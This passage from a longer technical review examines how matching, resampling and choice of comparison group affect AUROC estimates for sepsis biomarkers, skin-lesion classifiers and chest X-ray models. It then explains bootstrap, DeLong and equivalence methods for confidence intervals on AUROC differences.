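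Subtracting these differences from the programs' AUROCs gives borrowed scores of 0.496 to 0.505, almost exactly at chance. So the usual anatomical pattern did not help after matching. But slices from different people line up only roughly, so this check could miss an advantage from small differences in brain area. The team also developed its methods on the same 312 patients and describes all its tests as exploratory.

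### Sepsis: matched patients and different comparison groups

The same questions arise with blood tests. *Clinical Comparator Dependence of Inflammatory and Hematologic Biomarker Discrimination for Sepsis* (Sánchez-Vela, Llaca-Díaz and colleagues, 2026) studied 11 blood markers for sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. The data come from MIMIC-IV, which covers the same Boston hospital as the chest X-rays.

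They compared 525 emergency visits for sepsis with 1,497 visits without a suspected infection and 1,187 visits with a suspected infection but no sepsis. All the patients had a test for C-reactive protein (CRP), a marker of inflammation. Doctors had ordered the test in only 8% of otherwise eligible visits, so these patients may not be typical.

The team used profile matching, which matches group averages rather than pairing individual visits. It keeps every sepsis visit and selects the largest subset of the other group whose average on every matching variable is within 0.10 standard deviations of the sepsis group's. The variables included age, sex, race, insurance and four chronic conditions. The team also matched on the degree of organ dysfunction for patients without an infection, and on the site of the infection for those with one. This left 214 visits without an infection and 315 with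 one.

The table shows the AUROC for CRP and for two ratios of white blood cell counts:

| Marker | No infection, all visits | No infection, matched | Infection without sepsis, all visits | Infection without sepsis, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRP | 0.810 | 0.786 | 0.570 | 0.555 |
| Neutrophils to lymphocytes | 0.725 | 0.636 | 0.629 | 0.626 |
| Monocytes to lymphocytes | 0.715 | 0.630 | 0.625 | 0.591 |

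Matching made more difference in the comparison with uninfected patients, who were much less similar to the sepsis patients before matching. The largest imbalance was 2.58 standard deviations in that comparison and 0.62 in the comparison with infected patients. Matching can also raise the AUROC. For the ratio of neutrophils to monocytes, the AUROC rose from 0.545 to 0.579 in the comparison with infected patients.

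For CRP, the choice of comparison group affected AUROC far more than matching did. With the same sepsis visits, its matched AUROC was 0.231 lower against infected patients than against uninfected ones (95% interval 0.183 to 0.278). Without matching, the difference was 0.240. CRP seems to be a much better marker of infection than of sepsis. Matching changes the weights in the weighted sum, but choosing a different kind of negative also changes the chances *A*.

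Patients in two groups can differ even when the group averages are similar. The median age was about 63 in both the sepsis group and the matched uninfected group, but the middle half of the sepsis patients were between 52 and 73, while the middle half of the uninfected patients were between about 40 and 82. A marker with unusual values in both the young and the very old could still score higher because of that difference.

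The matched AUROCs are also pooled, without the adjustment that Janes and Pepe call for. The effect is probably small. The lymphocyte count, for example, had a matched AUROC of 0.654 against uninfected patients. The formula above would give an adjusted value of 0.66 if the matching variables explained 10% of the variation in lymphocyte counts, and 0.71 if they explained half.

Matching on organ dysfunction probably matters more. Sánchez-Vela and colleagues define sepsis as a suspected infection plus at least 2 points on a scale of organ dysfunction. The matched uninfected patients were seriously ill, with a median of 3 points, so a marker could no longer score well merely by responding to organ damage. That may be why matching lowered the AUROC of the lymphocyte count by 0.088 but that of CRP by only 0.024. The team couldn't match on organ dysfunction in the other comparison, because it distinguishes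 sepsis from infection without sepsis.

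## Skin lesions and chest X-rays: matching patients of different skin tone, sex or race

The matched sets described so far mostly pair patients who have a disease with patients who don't. Researchers also use matching to compare groups of patients. If a classifier does worse on dark skin than on light skin, skin tone may be the cause, but the groups may also differ in age or disease. An evaluator can match the groups on these other factors and then compare the classifier's performance on them.

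Matching the groups does not remove confounding within each group. Suppose most skin cancer patients are old and most patients with harmless lesions are young. A classifier that responds only to wrinkles would have a high AUROC. If the evaluator matches light-skinned and dark-skinned patients on diagnosis and age, both groups have the same relationship between age and cancer, so the classifier does about equally well in both. Equal AUROCs in matched groups are therefore no evidence that a classifier detects the disease itself.

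### A matched set of skin lesions

*Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set* (Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues, 2022) introduced Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI), a set of 656 photographs of skin lesions from Stanford's clinics. Doctors had biopsied every lesion, so the labels "benign" and "malignant" come from examining tissue rather than photographs.

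The team grouped patients by Fitzpatrick type, a scale from I (lightest) to VI (darkest) that describes how skin responds to ultraviolet light. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* points out that it was never meant as a general scale of skin tone.

For each lesion on dark skin (types V and VI), the team looked for a lesion on light skin (types I and II) with the same diagnosis under the microscope, from a patient of the same sex and within 10 years of the same age. Both diagnoses also had to be made within the same three-year period, because the clinics' phone cameras had improved over time. If no patient met all these conditions, the team accepted a similar kind of lesion, such as a different non-melanoma skin cancer, from a patient who met most of them. This kept the ratio of malignant to benign lesions the same.

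| Skin type | Benign | Malignant | Malignant lesions that are common cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| I–II | 159 | 49 | 42 |
| III–IV | 167 | 74 | 65 |
| V–VI | 159 | 48 | 16 |

The patients with types III and IV turned up during the search, and the team did not match them to anyone.

### Three classifiers on light and dark skin

Daneshjou and colleagues tested three classifiers. ModelDerm was available online, and the team trained the other two, DeepDerm on a mixture of image collections and HAM 10000 on the public collection of the same name. The three had AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.94 on their original test data and 0.56 to 0.67 on DDI as a whole. Three dermatologists also judged the photographs, and the number who voted "malignant" was their combined score.

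| AUROC (95% interval) | Light skin, all lesions | Dark skin, all lesions | Light skin, common diagnoses | Dark skin, common diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.64 (0.55–0.73) | 0.55 (0.46–0.64) | 0.68 (0.58–0.77) | 0.70 (0.57–0.82) |
| DeepDerm | 0.61 (0.50–0.71) | 0.50 (0.41–0.58) | 0.64 (0.54–0.75) | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) |
| HAM 10000 | 0.72 (0.63–0.79) | 0.57 (0.48–0.67) | 0.75 (0.66–0.82) | 0.62 (0.47–0.77) |
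| Dermatologists | 0.75 (0.68–0.81) | 0.62 (0.54–0.71) | 0.80 (0.73–0.85) | 0.81 (0.70–0.90) |

On all lesions, all three classifiers had lower AUROCs on dark skin, by 0.09 to 0.15. The team published intervals for the AUROCs but not for these differences. Treating the two groups as independent samples gives rough intervals of −0.04 to 0.22 for ModelDerm, −0.03 to 0.25 for DeepDerm and 0.03 to 0.27 for HAM 10000. Only the HAM 10000 interval excludes zero. All three gaps are in the same direction, which adds some support for a real difference, but less than three separate samples would, because the classifiers scored the same photographs.

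The gaps in sensitivity were larger. ModelDerm found 41% of the malignant lesions on light skin and 12% of those on dark skin (p = 0.0025), and DeepDerm found 69% and 23% (p < 0.001). These gaps partly reflect lower scores for dark skin overall, since DeepDerm also flagged 62% of the benign lesions on light skin but only 32% of those on dark skin. Unlike with high-risk and low-risk chest X-ray patients, a separate threshold would not have helped, because DeepDerm's AUROC on dark skin was 0.50, meaning it separated malignant from benign lesions no better than chance.

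### Rare cancers on dark skin

The matching left the two groups with the same share of malignant lesions but very different cancers. The last column of the table of lesion counts shows that 32 of the 48 malignant lesions on dark skin were uncommon cancers, compared with 7 of the 49 on light skin. These include Kaposi sarcoma, mycosis fungoides (a lymphoma that starts in the skin) and cancers that have spread from other organs. Most of the 32 can't have had a light-skinned partner with the same diagnosis, so the team must often have used its fallback rule.

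Leaving out uncommon diagnoses closes the AUROC gap for the dermatologists and for ModelDerm. This suggests that rare cancers, which are harder to recognize on any skin, caused much of their gap. DeepDerm and HAM 10000 still had lower AUROCs on dark skin, by 0.09 and 0.13. But only 16 malignant lesions remain in the dark-skin group, and the intervals for that group's AUROCs are at least 0.20 wide, so these results neither confirm nor rule out an effect of skin tone.

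The dermatologists also judged lesions differently in the two groups, despite similar AUROCs. Even among common diagnoses, their majority vote caught 93% of malignant lesions on light skin and 62% on dark skin. They were less likely to call both benign and malignant lesions malignant on dark skin.

### Fine-tuning and newer models

Daneshjou and colleagues then fine-tuned DeepDerm and HAM 10000 by continuing their training on 60% of the DDI images. They used another 20% to choose the best version and the last 20% for testing, and repeated this with 20 random splits. DeepDerm's average AUROC rose to 0.72 on light skin and 0.74 on dark skin, and HAM 10000's rose to 0.74 and 0.77. Three training methods designed to make models more robust across groups had not closed the gap when applied to DeepDerm's original training data.

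The team concludes that diverse training data can close the gap. The experiment supports this, but it does not show that the darker skin tones in the new training images were what closed it, because those images also contained the rare cancers. Each test portion had only about 10 malignant lesions on dark skin. The intervals, such as 0.69 to 0.80 for DeepDerm, are for the average over 20 splits of the same photographs, so they probably understate how much the result would vary with new patients.

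Four years later, Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, used DDI to test four newer networks: one trained on skin cancer images, two foundation models for dermatology (DermLIP and MONET), and a general-purpose image model (DINOv3). They left the networks unchanged and trained a logistic regression on the output of each to separate malignant from benign lesions. They then measured balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, in each of the three skin-tone groups.

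The gap between the best and worst group was 0.14 for the cancer network, 0.14 for DermLIP, 0.10 for MONET and 0.18 for DINOv3. The cancer network did worst on the lightest skin and DINOv3 on the darkest. All four intervals exclude zero, but this is weak evidence of a real gap because the difference between the highest and lowest of three values can't be negative. With only 55 to 77 test images per group, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 0.11 if the true balanced accuracy were 0.7 in every group. The results are compatible with no skin-tone gap or with a moderate one in either direction. Kunwor and colleagues also treat DDI as matched on disease, although the middle group was never matched and the cancers differ between the other two.

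Evidence from other datasets still suggests a gap. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a meta-analysis of 18 studies, found that accuracy tended to be higher on lighter skin. This comparison can't separate the effect of skin tone from that of diagnosis unless the individual studies did.

### The underdiagnosis dispute

Chest X-ray collections are large enough to compare many more patients. In *CheXclusion*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers on three public collections and compared sensitivity between groups. For each of 14 labels in MIMIC-CXR, they calculated the difference between the highest and lowest group sensitivities. The average difference was 0.072 for sex, 0.100 for type of insurance, 0.226 for race and 0.245 for age. The differences for race and age are larger partly because they compare the extremes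 of six racial groups and five age groups, some very small, while the difference for sex compares only two groups.

In a follow-up, *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) focused on the label "no finding", which means that the X-ray shows no disease. They defined the underdiagnosis rate as the share of patients with a finding whom the classifier labels "no finding". If a hospital used the classifier to decide whom a doctor sees first, these patients would go to the back of the queue.

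In MIMIC-CXR, the underdiagnosis rate was higher for women, Black and Hispanic patients, patients under 20, and patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. It was often higher still for patients in two of these groups. Groups with more underdiagnosis also had a smaller share of healthy patients wrongly labeled as sick. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue that random errors would raise both rates, so the classifier must be selectively labeling patients in these groups as healthy.

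The pattern differed in the collection from the US National Institutes of Health, where men and patients over 80 had the highest underdiagnosis rates, though the estimate for the oldest group is based on very few images. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports similar gaps in a newer kind of model. One vision-language model's underdiagnosis rate in MIMIC-CXR differed by about 20 percentage points between women aged 18 to 40 and women over 80.

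Two letters objected that the groups differ in more than sex or race. One was *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias by machine learning algorithms* (Mukherjee, Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2022). In the other, Bernhardt and colleagues made their point about prevalence and single thresholds, and also warned of a more serious problem. Doctors may have missed disease more often in some groups, which would make the labels wrong. They call this annotation shift.

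Wrong labels can make an unfair classifier look better than a fair one. Suppose that 1,000 patients in one group are sick, but their doctors recorded 200 of them as healthy. A classifier that copies the doctors' labels misses 20% of the sick patients, but it matches the records perfectly, so its measured underdiagnosis rate is 0%. A classifier that recognizes all 1,000 as sick also has a measured rate of 0%, but 200 of its correct diagnoses count as false alarms, which makes it look biased.

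Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues published a reply to both letters. In their original paper, they had already argued that equal underdiagnosis rates remain desirable even when prevalence differs, because a group whose sick patients the classifier misses more often is at a disadvantage whatever the reason. They also rejected separate thresholds for each group as a simple remedy, because thresholds are hard to estimate for small groups, the number of groups multiplies with each added attribute, and self-reported race has no clear boundaries.

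### Resampling the test set

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, tested how much of the gap comes from differences between the groups. They compared White, Asian and Black patients in MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, a collection from Stanford. Three of the paper's four authors also co-wrote the letter by Bernhardt and colleagues.

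They resampled the test images with replacement so that the three groups became equal in size and similar in age and disease prevalence. Suppose that a classifier labels as healthy 10% of sick patients over 60 and 30% of younger sick patients, whatever their race. If 70% of the sick White patients but only 40% of the sick Black patients are over 60, the underdiagnosis rates are 16% and 22%. Drawing older Black patients more often, until 70% of the sick Black patients in the sample are over 60, lowers the second rate to 16%.

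In the real data, Glocker and colleagues used one threshold for all patients, chosen to give an overall false-positive rate of 0.20. For the label "no finding", the false-positive rate is the underdiagnosis rate.

| | White, original | Black, original | White, resampled | Black, resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underdiagnosis rate, CheXpert | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Underdiagnosis rate, MIMIC-CXR | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
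| Sensitivity for pleural effusion, CheXpert | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Sensitivity for pleural effusion, MIMIC-CXR | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| AUROC for pleural effusion, CheXpert | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| AUROC for pleural effusion, MIMIC-CXR | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

The gap in underdiagnosis between Black and White patients disappeared in CheXpert and shrank from 0.06 to 0.01 in MIMIC-CXR. The underdiagnosis rate counts only patients who have a finding, so the change must come from which sick patients are in the set, not just from the proportion of healthy patients. In the original MIMIC-CXR test set, Black patients were on average five years younger than White patients. About 26% of their images with a finding showed a pleural effusion, compared with 38% for White patients. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that effusions were less common among underdiagnosed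 patients than among sick patients in general, so a group with fewer effusions should have a higher underdiagnosis rate.

The gap in sensitivity for pleural effusion did not shrink in either collection. Glocker and colleagues conclude that the classifiers are worse at detecting effusions in Black patients. The AUROCs support this for CheXpert (0.85 against 0.87) but not for MIMIC-CXR, where the AUROC was slightly higher for Black patients. There, the classifier distinguished Black patients with effusions from those without at least as well, but it gave Black patients lower scores overall, so more of their effusions fell below the shared threshold.

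Resampling can also create a gap. For "no finding" in CheXpert, men and women both had an AUROC of 0.87 on the original test set, but after resampling men had 0.89 and women 0.87. The resampling equalized age and prevalence across races but not across sexes, and it changed the racial mix of both sexes.

The intervals after resampling are too narrow. The interval for effusion sensitivity in Black patients in CheXpert shrank from 0.68–0.74 to 0.71–0.73. Drawing the same images repeatedly adds no information about new patients, so the resampled estimate should be no more certain than the original.

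In another test, Glocker and colleagues trained classifiers on one collection, MIMIC-CXR or CheXpert, and tested them on the other. The underdiagnosis rate for Black patients was 0.25 in MIMIC-CXR and 0.23 in CheXpert, whichever collection the classifier was trained on. They take this as a sign that the gap comes from the test patients rather than the model. But the rates would also match if the classifiers had learned the same bias from both collections. This is possible because both collections come from US hospitals and take their labels from radiologists' reports.

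### The same rebalancing with a foundation model

In *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026) used rebalanced test sets from MIMIC-CXR to study Rad-DINO, a foundation model for chest X-rays. They left Rad-DINO unchanged and compared three ways of turning its output into predictions for eight labels: a single linear layer for each label, a small neural network, and attention pooling, which learns how to combine information from different parts of the image and from four of Rad-DINO's layers. They also measured how well a patient's race could be predicted from the resulting features.

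| AUROC for | Linear layer | Small network | Attention pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.791 | 0.812 | 0.855 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.886 | 0.908 | 0.940 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.908 | 0.919 | 0.944 |
| Identifying Black patients | 0.893 | 0.809 | 0.946 |

Attention pooling was the most accurate for all eight labels, but it did not consistently reduce the gaps between groups. Compared with the linear layer, it reduced the gaps between races for lung lesions but increased the gaps between frontal and side views for atelectasis.

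Features that identified race more accurately did not lead to larger gaps either. Pooling only early layers lowered the AUROC for identifying Black patients to 0.880, yet the gaps were among the largest. The gaps were also large with evenly spaced layers, where that AUROC was 0.946. Gupta and colleagues conclude that neither overall accuracy nor the strength of race information predicts fairness, so developers have to measure the gaps for each task.

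They also write that rebalancing ensures that differences in AUROC reflect the model's behavior and not differences in prevalence, but this claim is too strong. Prevalence by itself doesn't change the AUROC. The balancing they describe equalizes group sizes and preserves prevalence, but they don't mention balancing age or how advanced the disease is, so the groups could still differ in how hard their X-rays are to read.

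### When equalizing removes a real gap

The strongest objection to matching is that the patients who come to a hospital are not matched. In the invented example, the classifier performs equally well on Black and White patients of the same age, and resampling correctly shows this. But among the patients who come to the hospital, the classifier misses 22% of sick Black patients and 16% of sick White patients. The resampled rate of 16% describes a group of patients that doesn't exist, and reporting it alone would hide the extra missed cases. If only the original rates were reported, an evaluator might look for racial bias in the classifier when the problem is its poor performance on younger patients.

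The meaning of a closed gap therefore depends on which factor the evaluator equalized. In the pneumothorax study by Olesen and colleagues, the gap between men and women was no longer significant after they balanced the data by chest drains, but relying on drains is still a fault in the classifier. Age is different because disease may be harder for any reader to see in some age groups, though a developer may still be able to reduce the gap by training on more patients of that age.

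With skin lesions, this factor is the disease itself. The cancer network that Kunwor and colleagues tested had a balanced accuracy of 0.62 on eight types of lesion like those in its training data, but only 0.21 on seven broad categories of mostly non-cancerous skin conditions, where guessing would give 0.14. The two tasks are too different for an exact comparison with the skin-tone gaps, but the drop is large. If a clinic's dark-skinned patients came mainly with eczema and infections and its light-skinned patients mainly with suspected cancer, the network would work far worse for the dark-skinned patients, but a test set matched on diagnosis would show almost none of that difference.

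## Computing a bootstrap interval for a difference in AUROC

Most of the results so far are differences between two AUROCs, each with its own sampling error. Wang and colleagues estimated the uncertainty of such differences with the bootstrap, which simulates drawing new patients by repeatedly resampling the test set. Images are drawn with replacement, so a resample can contain some images several times and others not at all.

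### The percentile bootstrap step by step

An AUROC is the average share of negatives that a positive outscores. Suppose a classifier has three positives, which outscore 100%, 90% and 50% of the negatives. Its AUROC is 0.80. A resample containing the first positive once and the third twice has an AUROC of 0.67, and one containing the first twice and the second once has an AUROC of 0.97. This example resamples only the positives, but a real bootstrap resamples the negatives too. The spread of AUROCs over many resamples estimates the sampling error.

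To compare a classifier's AUROC in low-risk and high-risk patients:

1. Draw positives from the low-risk group with replacement, as many as the group contains. Then do the same with its negatives.
2. Repeat step 1 in the high-risk group.
3. Compute the AUROC in each resampled group and subtract one from the other.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 many times. Wang and colleagues did so 10,000 times for each of their 13 findings.
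5. Sort the 10,000 differences. The 250th smallest and the 250th largest are the limits of a 95% interval.

These limits are the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles, which is why this is called a percentile interval.

Drawing positives and negatives separately keeps the number of each fixed. If a large group had only three positives and the program drew images without regard to label, about 5% of the resamples would contain no positives, so their AUROC would be undefined. The steps treat every image as independent, although many patients contributed several images.

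### Why overlapping intervals can hide a difference

For "pleural other", the published intervals for the lowest-risk and highest-risk quarters are enough to approximate the interval for the difference between them. If the sampling error follows a bell curve, a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so dividing its width by 3.92 gives the standard error:

| | Lowest-risk 25% | Highest-risk 25% |
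|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.837 | 0.759 |
| 95% interval | 0.787 to 0.884 | 0.710 to 0.805 |
| Width | 0.097 | 0.095 |
| Standard error | 0.0247 | 0.0242 |

The two groups share no images, so the squares of their standard errors add up:

$$\text{SE of the difference} = \sqrt{0.0247^2 + 0.0242^2} = 0.0346$$

The difference is 0.078, and its 95% interval is 0.078 ± 1.96 × 0.0346, or 0.010 to 0.146.

This interval excludes zero even though the two original intervals overlap between 0.787 and 0.805. Requiring the intervals not to overlap, as readers often do, is too strict a test of significance. The AUROCs would have to differ by more than the sum of the intervals' half-widths, about 0.096, to pass it. A difference of 0.068 is enough for significance, because chance is unlikely to make one AUROC far too high and the other far too low at the same time.

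In another example, from the mammography study by Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues, the interval for the detector's AUROC was 0.686 to 0.785 when they trained it on Newfoundland data alone and 0.582 to 0.703 when they added positives from the Chinese database. The intervals overlap, but the difference is significant (p = 0.015).

### Correcting for 13 findings

A study that tests 13 findings at the 5% level has a 49% chance (1 − 0.95¹³) of at least one significant result even if no finding has a real gap, assuming the tests are independent.

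The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons, here 0.05 / 13 = 0.0038 for each finding, or 0.0019 in each tail. The limits move out to the 0.19th and 99.81st percentiles, and the multiplier in the bell-curve approximation rises from 1.96 to 2.89. The corrected interval for "pleural other" is 0.078 ± 2.89 × 0.0346, or −0.022 to 0.178. It includes zero, which agrees with the published result.

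Consolidation has almost the same gap, 0.076, but a smaller standard error of 0.024. Its corrected interval is about 0.007 to 0.145, so its gap is significant.

With 10,000 resamples, only about 19 lie beyond each corrected limit, compared with 250 for an ordinary 95% limit, so the corrected limits depend more on the random draws. For "pleural other", running the bootstrap again would typically move a corrected limit by about 0.0025 and an uncorrected one by 0.0009. That doesn't change the conclusion here, but it could if a limit were closer to zero. Getting 250 resamples beyond each corrected limit would take 130,000 in total. This is usually practical, since André and colleagues found that a bootstrap takes seconds on typical medical test sets and estimate a few hours at worst for millions of cases.

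The Bonferroni correction works however the findings are related, but it can be stricter than necessary. Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues used the Holm method, which gives the same protection and is never stricter. For their three comparisons, it multiplies the smallest p-value by three and the next by two, and leaves the largest unchanged, provided this keeps the p-values in the same order.

A bootstrap can also produce p-values. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* shifts the resampled differences so that they center on zero, then counts how many are at least as far from zero as the observed difference. With its 1,000 resamples, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001, and a p-value near 0.05 has a simulation error of about 0.007.

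### Test sets that share images

Separate draws are right for comparing the risk groups but wrong for comparing the standard test set with the matched one, because the matched set is part of the standard set and contains all of its positives. If a resample repeats the easiest positives, both AUROCs should rise, and much of that error should cancel when one is subtracted from the other.

The program should therefore draw once from the standard set and compute both AUROCs from that draw. The standard AUROC uses all the drawn images. The matched AUROC uses the same drawn positives, but only those drawn negatives that belong to the matched set. The standard error of the difference is then

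$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_1^2 + \text{SE}_2^2 - 2\,r\,\text{SE}_1\,\text{SE}_2}$$

where *r* is the correlation between the two AUROCs across resamples. Separate draws force *r* to be zero. When the true correlation is positive, this makes the interval too wide.

Wang and colleagues don't say whether they used shared draws, but their results for the reweighted set suggest that they did not. This set contains the same images as the standard set, with different weights. For lung lesions, the AUROC fell from 0.756 (0.737 to 0.775) to 0.720 (0.697 to 0.742), one of the larger falls, but they report that the change was not significant.

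The standard errors are 0.0097 and 0.0115. With separate draws, the corrected interval for the fall of 0.036 would be −0.007 to 0.079, which includes zero. With shared draws, the correlation should be about 0.0097 / 0.0115 = 0.84 if an image's weight is unrelated to how well the classifier ranks it. The interval would then be 0.018 to 0.054.

Under the same approximation, the falls for pneumothorax, consolidation and pneumonia are also significant, so the published count of six significant falls out of 13 is probably too low. The matched results don't change, because all 13 falls were already significant.

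### Checking the width of an interval

Hanley and McNeil's 1982 paper gives a formula for the standard error of an AUROC that needs only the AUROC itself, *A*, and the numbers of positives, *P*, and negatives, *N*:

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{A(1-A) + (P-1)(Q_1 - A^2) + (N-1)(Q_2 - A^2)}{P\,N}$$

$$Q_1 = \frac{A}{2-A}, \qquad Q_2 = \frac{2A^2}{1+A}$$

*Q*₁ approximates the chance that two random positives both outscore the same negative, and *Q*₂ the chance that one random positive outscores two negatives. The formula assumes a particular shape for the score distributions, so it is better as a plausibility check than as a replacement for the bootstrap.

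The chest X-ray study needs such a check. It has two tables of AUROCs by risk group, one with risk estimated from embeddings of the notes and the other with risk estimated from word counts. Each quarter or half should contain the same number of images in both tables, but the intervals in the word-count table are typically 1.4 to 1.5 times as wide. Wang and colleagues do not explain the difference.

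Enlarged cardiomediastinum is a convenient test case because the notes barely predict it, so each group should have roughly the average share of positives, 2.6%. That is about 270 of the 10,400 images in the middle half. With the AUROC of 0.725 from the first table, the formula gives a standard error of 0.018 and an interval 0.070 wide. The published interval is close to this in the first table, at 0.061 wide, but much wider in the second, at 0.102.

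The intervals in the second table may be wider because they are Bonferroni-corrected and those in the first are not, which would make them 2.89 / 1.96 = 1.47 times as wide. The first table is almost certainly uncorrected, since otherwise the gap for "pleural other" would have been significant. The word-count analysis may instead have used only half the images, which would give a ratio of 1.41.

Neither explanation fits all the evidence. The intervals for sensitivity are about equally wide in the two analyses, which is evidence against a smaller sample. But if the second table were corrected, its gap for enlarged cardiomediastinum (0.775 against 0.654) should be significant, and Wang and colleagues don't mark it as significant. A caption stating the confidence level and the number of images would have settled the question.

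The check also casts doubt on the "pleural other" example. All the published interval limits for sensitivity in the low-risk group are multiples of 1/35, so the group probably has only 35 positives. With that many, the formula gives a standard error of 0.042, compared with the 0.025 implied by the published interval. If the scores were bell-shaped with equal spread, the standard error would be about 0.033. Even with this smaller error, the uncorrected interval for the gap would be −0.002 to 0.158, which just includes zero.

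The discrepancy may arise partly because a bootstrap can only reuse the positives in the sample. If those 35 are more alike than positives in general, the interval will be too narrow. The gap also reverses when the risk comes from word counts: AUROC is then 0.738 in the low-risk group and 0.783 in the high-risk group. The evidence for a gap in this finding is weak even without the correction.

### DeLong, bias-corrected and studentized intervals

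DeLong's method needs no resampling. For each positive, it finds the share of negatives with a lower score, and for each negative, the share of positives with a higher one. If the variances of these two sets of shares are *V*₊ and *V*₋, then

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{V_+}{P} + \frac{V_-}{N}$$

When two classifiers score the same images, the method also estimates how their AUROCs vary together. *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* explains that the test then divides the difference in AUROC by its standard error and gets a p-value from the normal distribution.

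DeLong's method is fast and gives the same result every time. Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues used it to compute p-values and to check bootstrap intervals based on 2,000 resamples. However, the standard paired version requires two scores for every image, so it can't directly compare a classifier's AUROC on a full test set with its AUROC on part of that set. A bootstrap can make this comparison by computing both AUROCs from each resample.

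Another drawback of the normal approximation is that its interval is symmetric around the estimate and can extend past 1. For example, an AUROC of 0.98 with a standard error of 0.015 has a 95% interval with an upper limit of 1.009.

DeLong's test can also fail when used to check whether adding a new marker improves an existing model. The test assumes that the difference in AUROC is normally distributed, but *Improving the Estimation of Prediction Increment Measures in Logistic and Survival Analysis* cites work by Demler and colleagues, who found that in this case the distribution is strongly skewed, with a median near zero. This affects attempts to measure how much an image adds to a prediction based on prior risk, but not the comparison of one fixed classifier on two test sets.

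The bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) interval starts from the same resamples as the percentile interval but reads off different percentiles. Its lower limit is at the percentile

$$\Phi\!\left(z_0 + \frac{z_0 - 1.96}{1 - a\,(z_0 - 1.96)}\right)$$

and its upper limit has +1.96 in both places, where Φ has the same meaning as before. The bias correction *z*₀ depends on how many resampled values are below the original estimate and is zero if exactly half are. The acceleration *a* corrects for skewness, which the method measures by leaving out one case at a time.

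If 55% of the resampled values are below the estimate and *a* is zero, the limits move from the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles to the 4.4th and 98.6th. With a correction for 13 findings, only about 8 of 10,000 resamples would lie above the upper limit, so BCa intervals can need even more resamples.

A studentized interval computes a standard error within every resample and divides the resampled value's difference from the original estimate by that standard error. It then multiplies the percentiles of these ratios by the original standard error to get the limits. This accounts for differences in precision between resamples. The method fails if a resample separates positives and negatives perfectly, because DeLong's standard error is then zero.

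### How often the intervals contain the true value

A 95% interval should contain the true value in about 95% of samples, and the share in which it actually does is called its coverage. André and colleagues measured coverage with 19 trained models on each of 12 medical image classification tasks. They fitted a smooth distribution to each model's outputs and treated it as the true distribution, so they knew the true AUROC. Then they drew thousands of artificial test sets and counted how often each type of interval contained that AUROC.

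The percentile interval was the most reliable across all the settings tested. BCa had better coverage for AUROC in small test sets, but it failed badly for some other statistics, such as the median. The basic bootstrap, which reflects the percentile limits around the estimate, was usually the worst.

For a typical model, the percentile interval for AUROC reached 92.5% coverage with about 25 images. But an interval with good coverage can still be too wide to be useful. Even with 1,000 images, a typical AUROC interval was wider than 0.05.

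Test sets with few positives are a greater concern. André and colleagues found that intervals with unusually poor coverage came mostly from imbalanced data. With 50 images, for example, 18 of the 23 such intervals for balanced accuracy came from imbalanced test sets. They did not report this breakdown for AUROC, and they did not test DeLong intervals, studentized intervals, or differences between AUROCs. Their results support the percentile interval as a default for the chest X-ray study but don't establish its coverage for a gap that depends on 35 positives.

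Bootstrap intervals are also less reliable when performance is close to perfect. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) tested the bootstrap on simple proportions, such as sensitivity, and found substantial coverage problems with the percentile interval when the true proportion was 0.90 or 0.95.

For example, if a classifier's true sensitivity is 0.95 and the test set has 20 positives, there is a 36% chance that it detects all 20. When it does, every resample has a sensitivity of 1, so the interval runs from 1 to 1 and misses the true value. Coverage therefore can't exceed 64%. An AUROC interval collapses to 1 in the same way when every positive in the test set outscores every negative.

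BCa did better in these simulations, with reliable coverage for proportions below 0.90 and samples above 50. Adding one artificial success and one artificial failure before resampling gave acceptable coverage at every sample size and proportion tested, with narrower intervals than BCa. This adjustment is for proportions and would need separate testing for AUROC.

### When the interval contains zero

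An interval that contains zero doesn't show that two AUROCs are equal, because it also contains other values, some of which may be large enough to matter. To show that a difference is small, an evaluator has to decide beforehand on the largest difference that would be unimportant, then test whether the data rule out anything larger.

*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* uses this approach, called equivalence testing, for accuracy and balanced accuracy. The margin, set before the radiologists read the main set of cases, was 10 percentage points in either direction. Two results count as equivalent if the 90% bootstrap interval for their difference lies entirely within the margin. The method uses a 90% interval because it consists of two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each end of the margin.

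The table compares three models that received the X-ray with a model that received only the question, and then that text-only model with the majority answer of three radiologists:

| Comparison | Difference (points) | 95% interval | 90% interval | Significant? | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B minus text-only model | 10.4 | 7.9 to 12.9 | 8.5 to 12.4 | Yes | Not shown |
| Qwen3-VL-32B minus text-only model | 7.7 | 5.3 to 10.0 | 5.6 to 9.6 | Yes | Yes |
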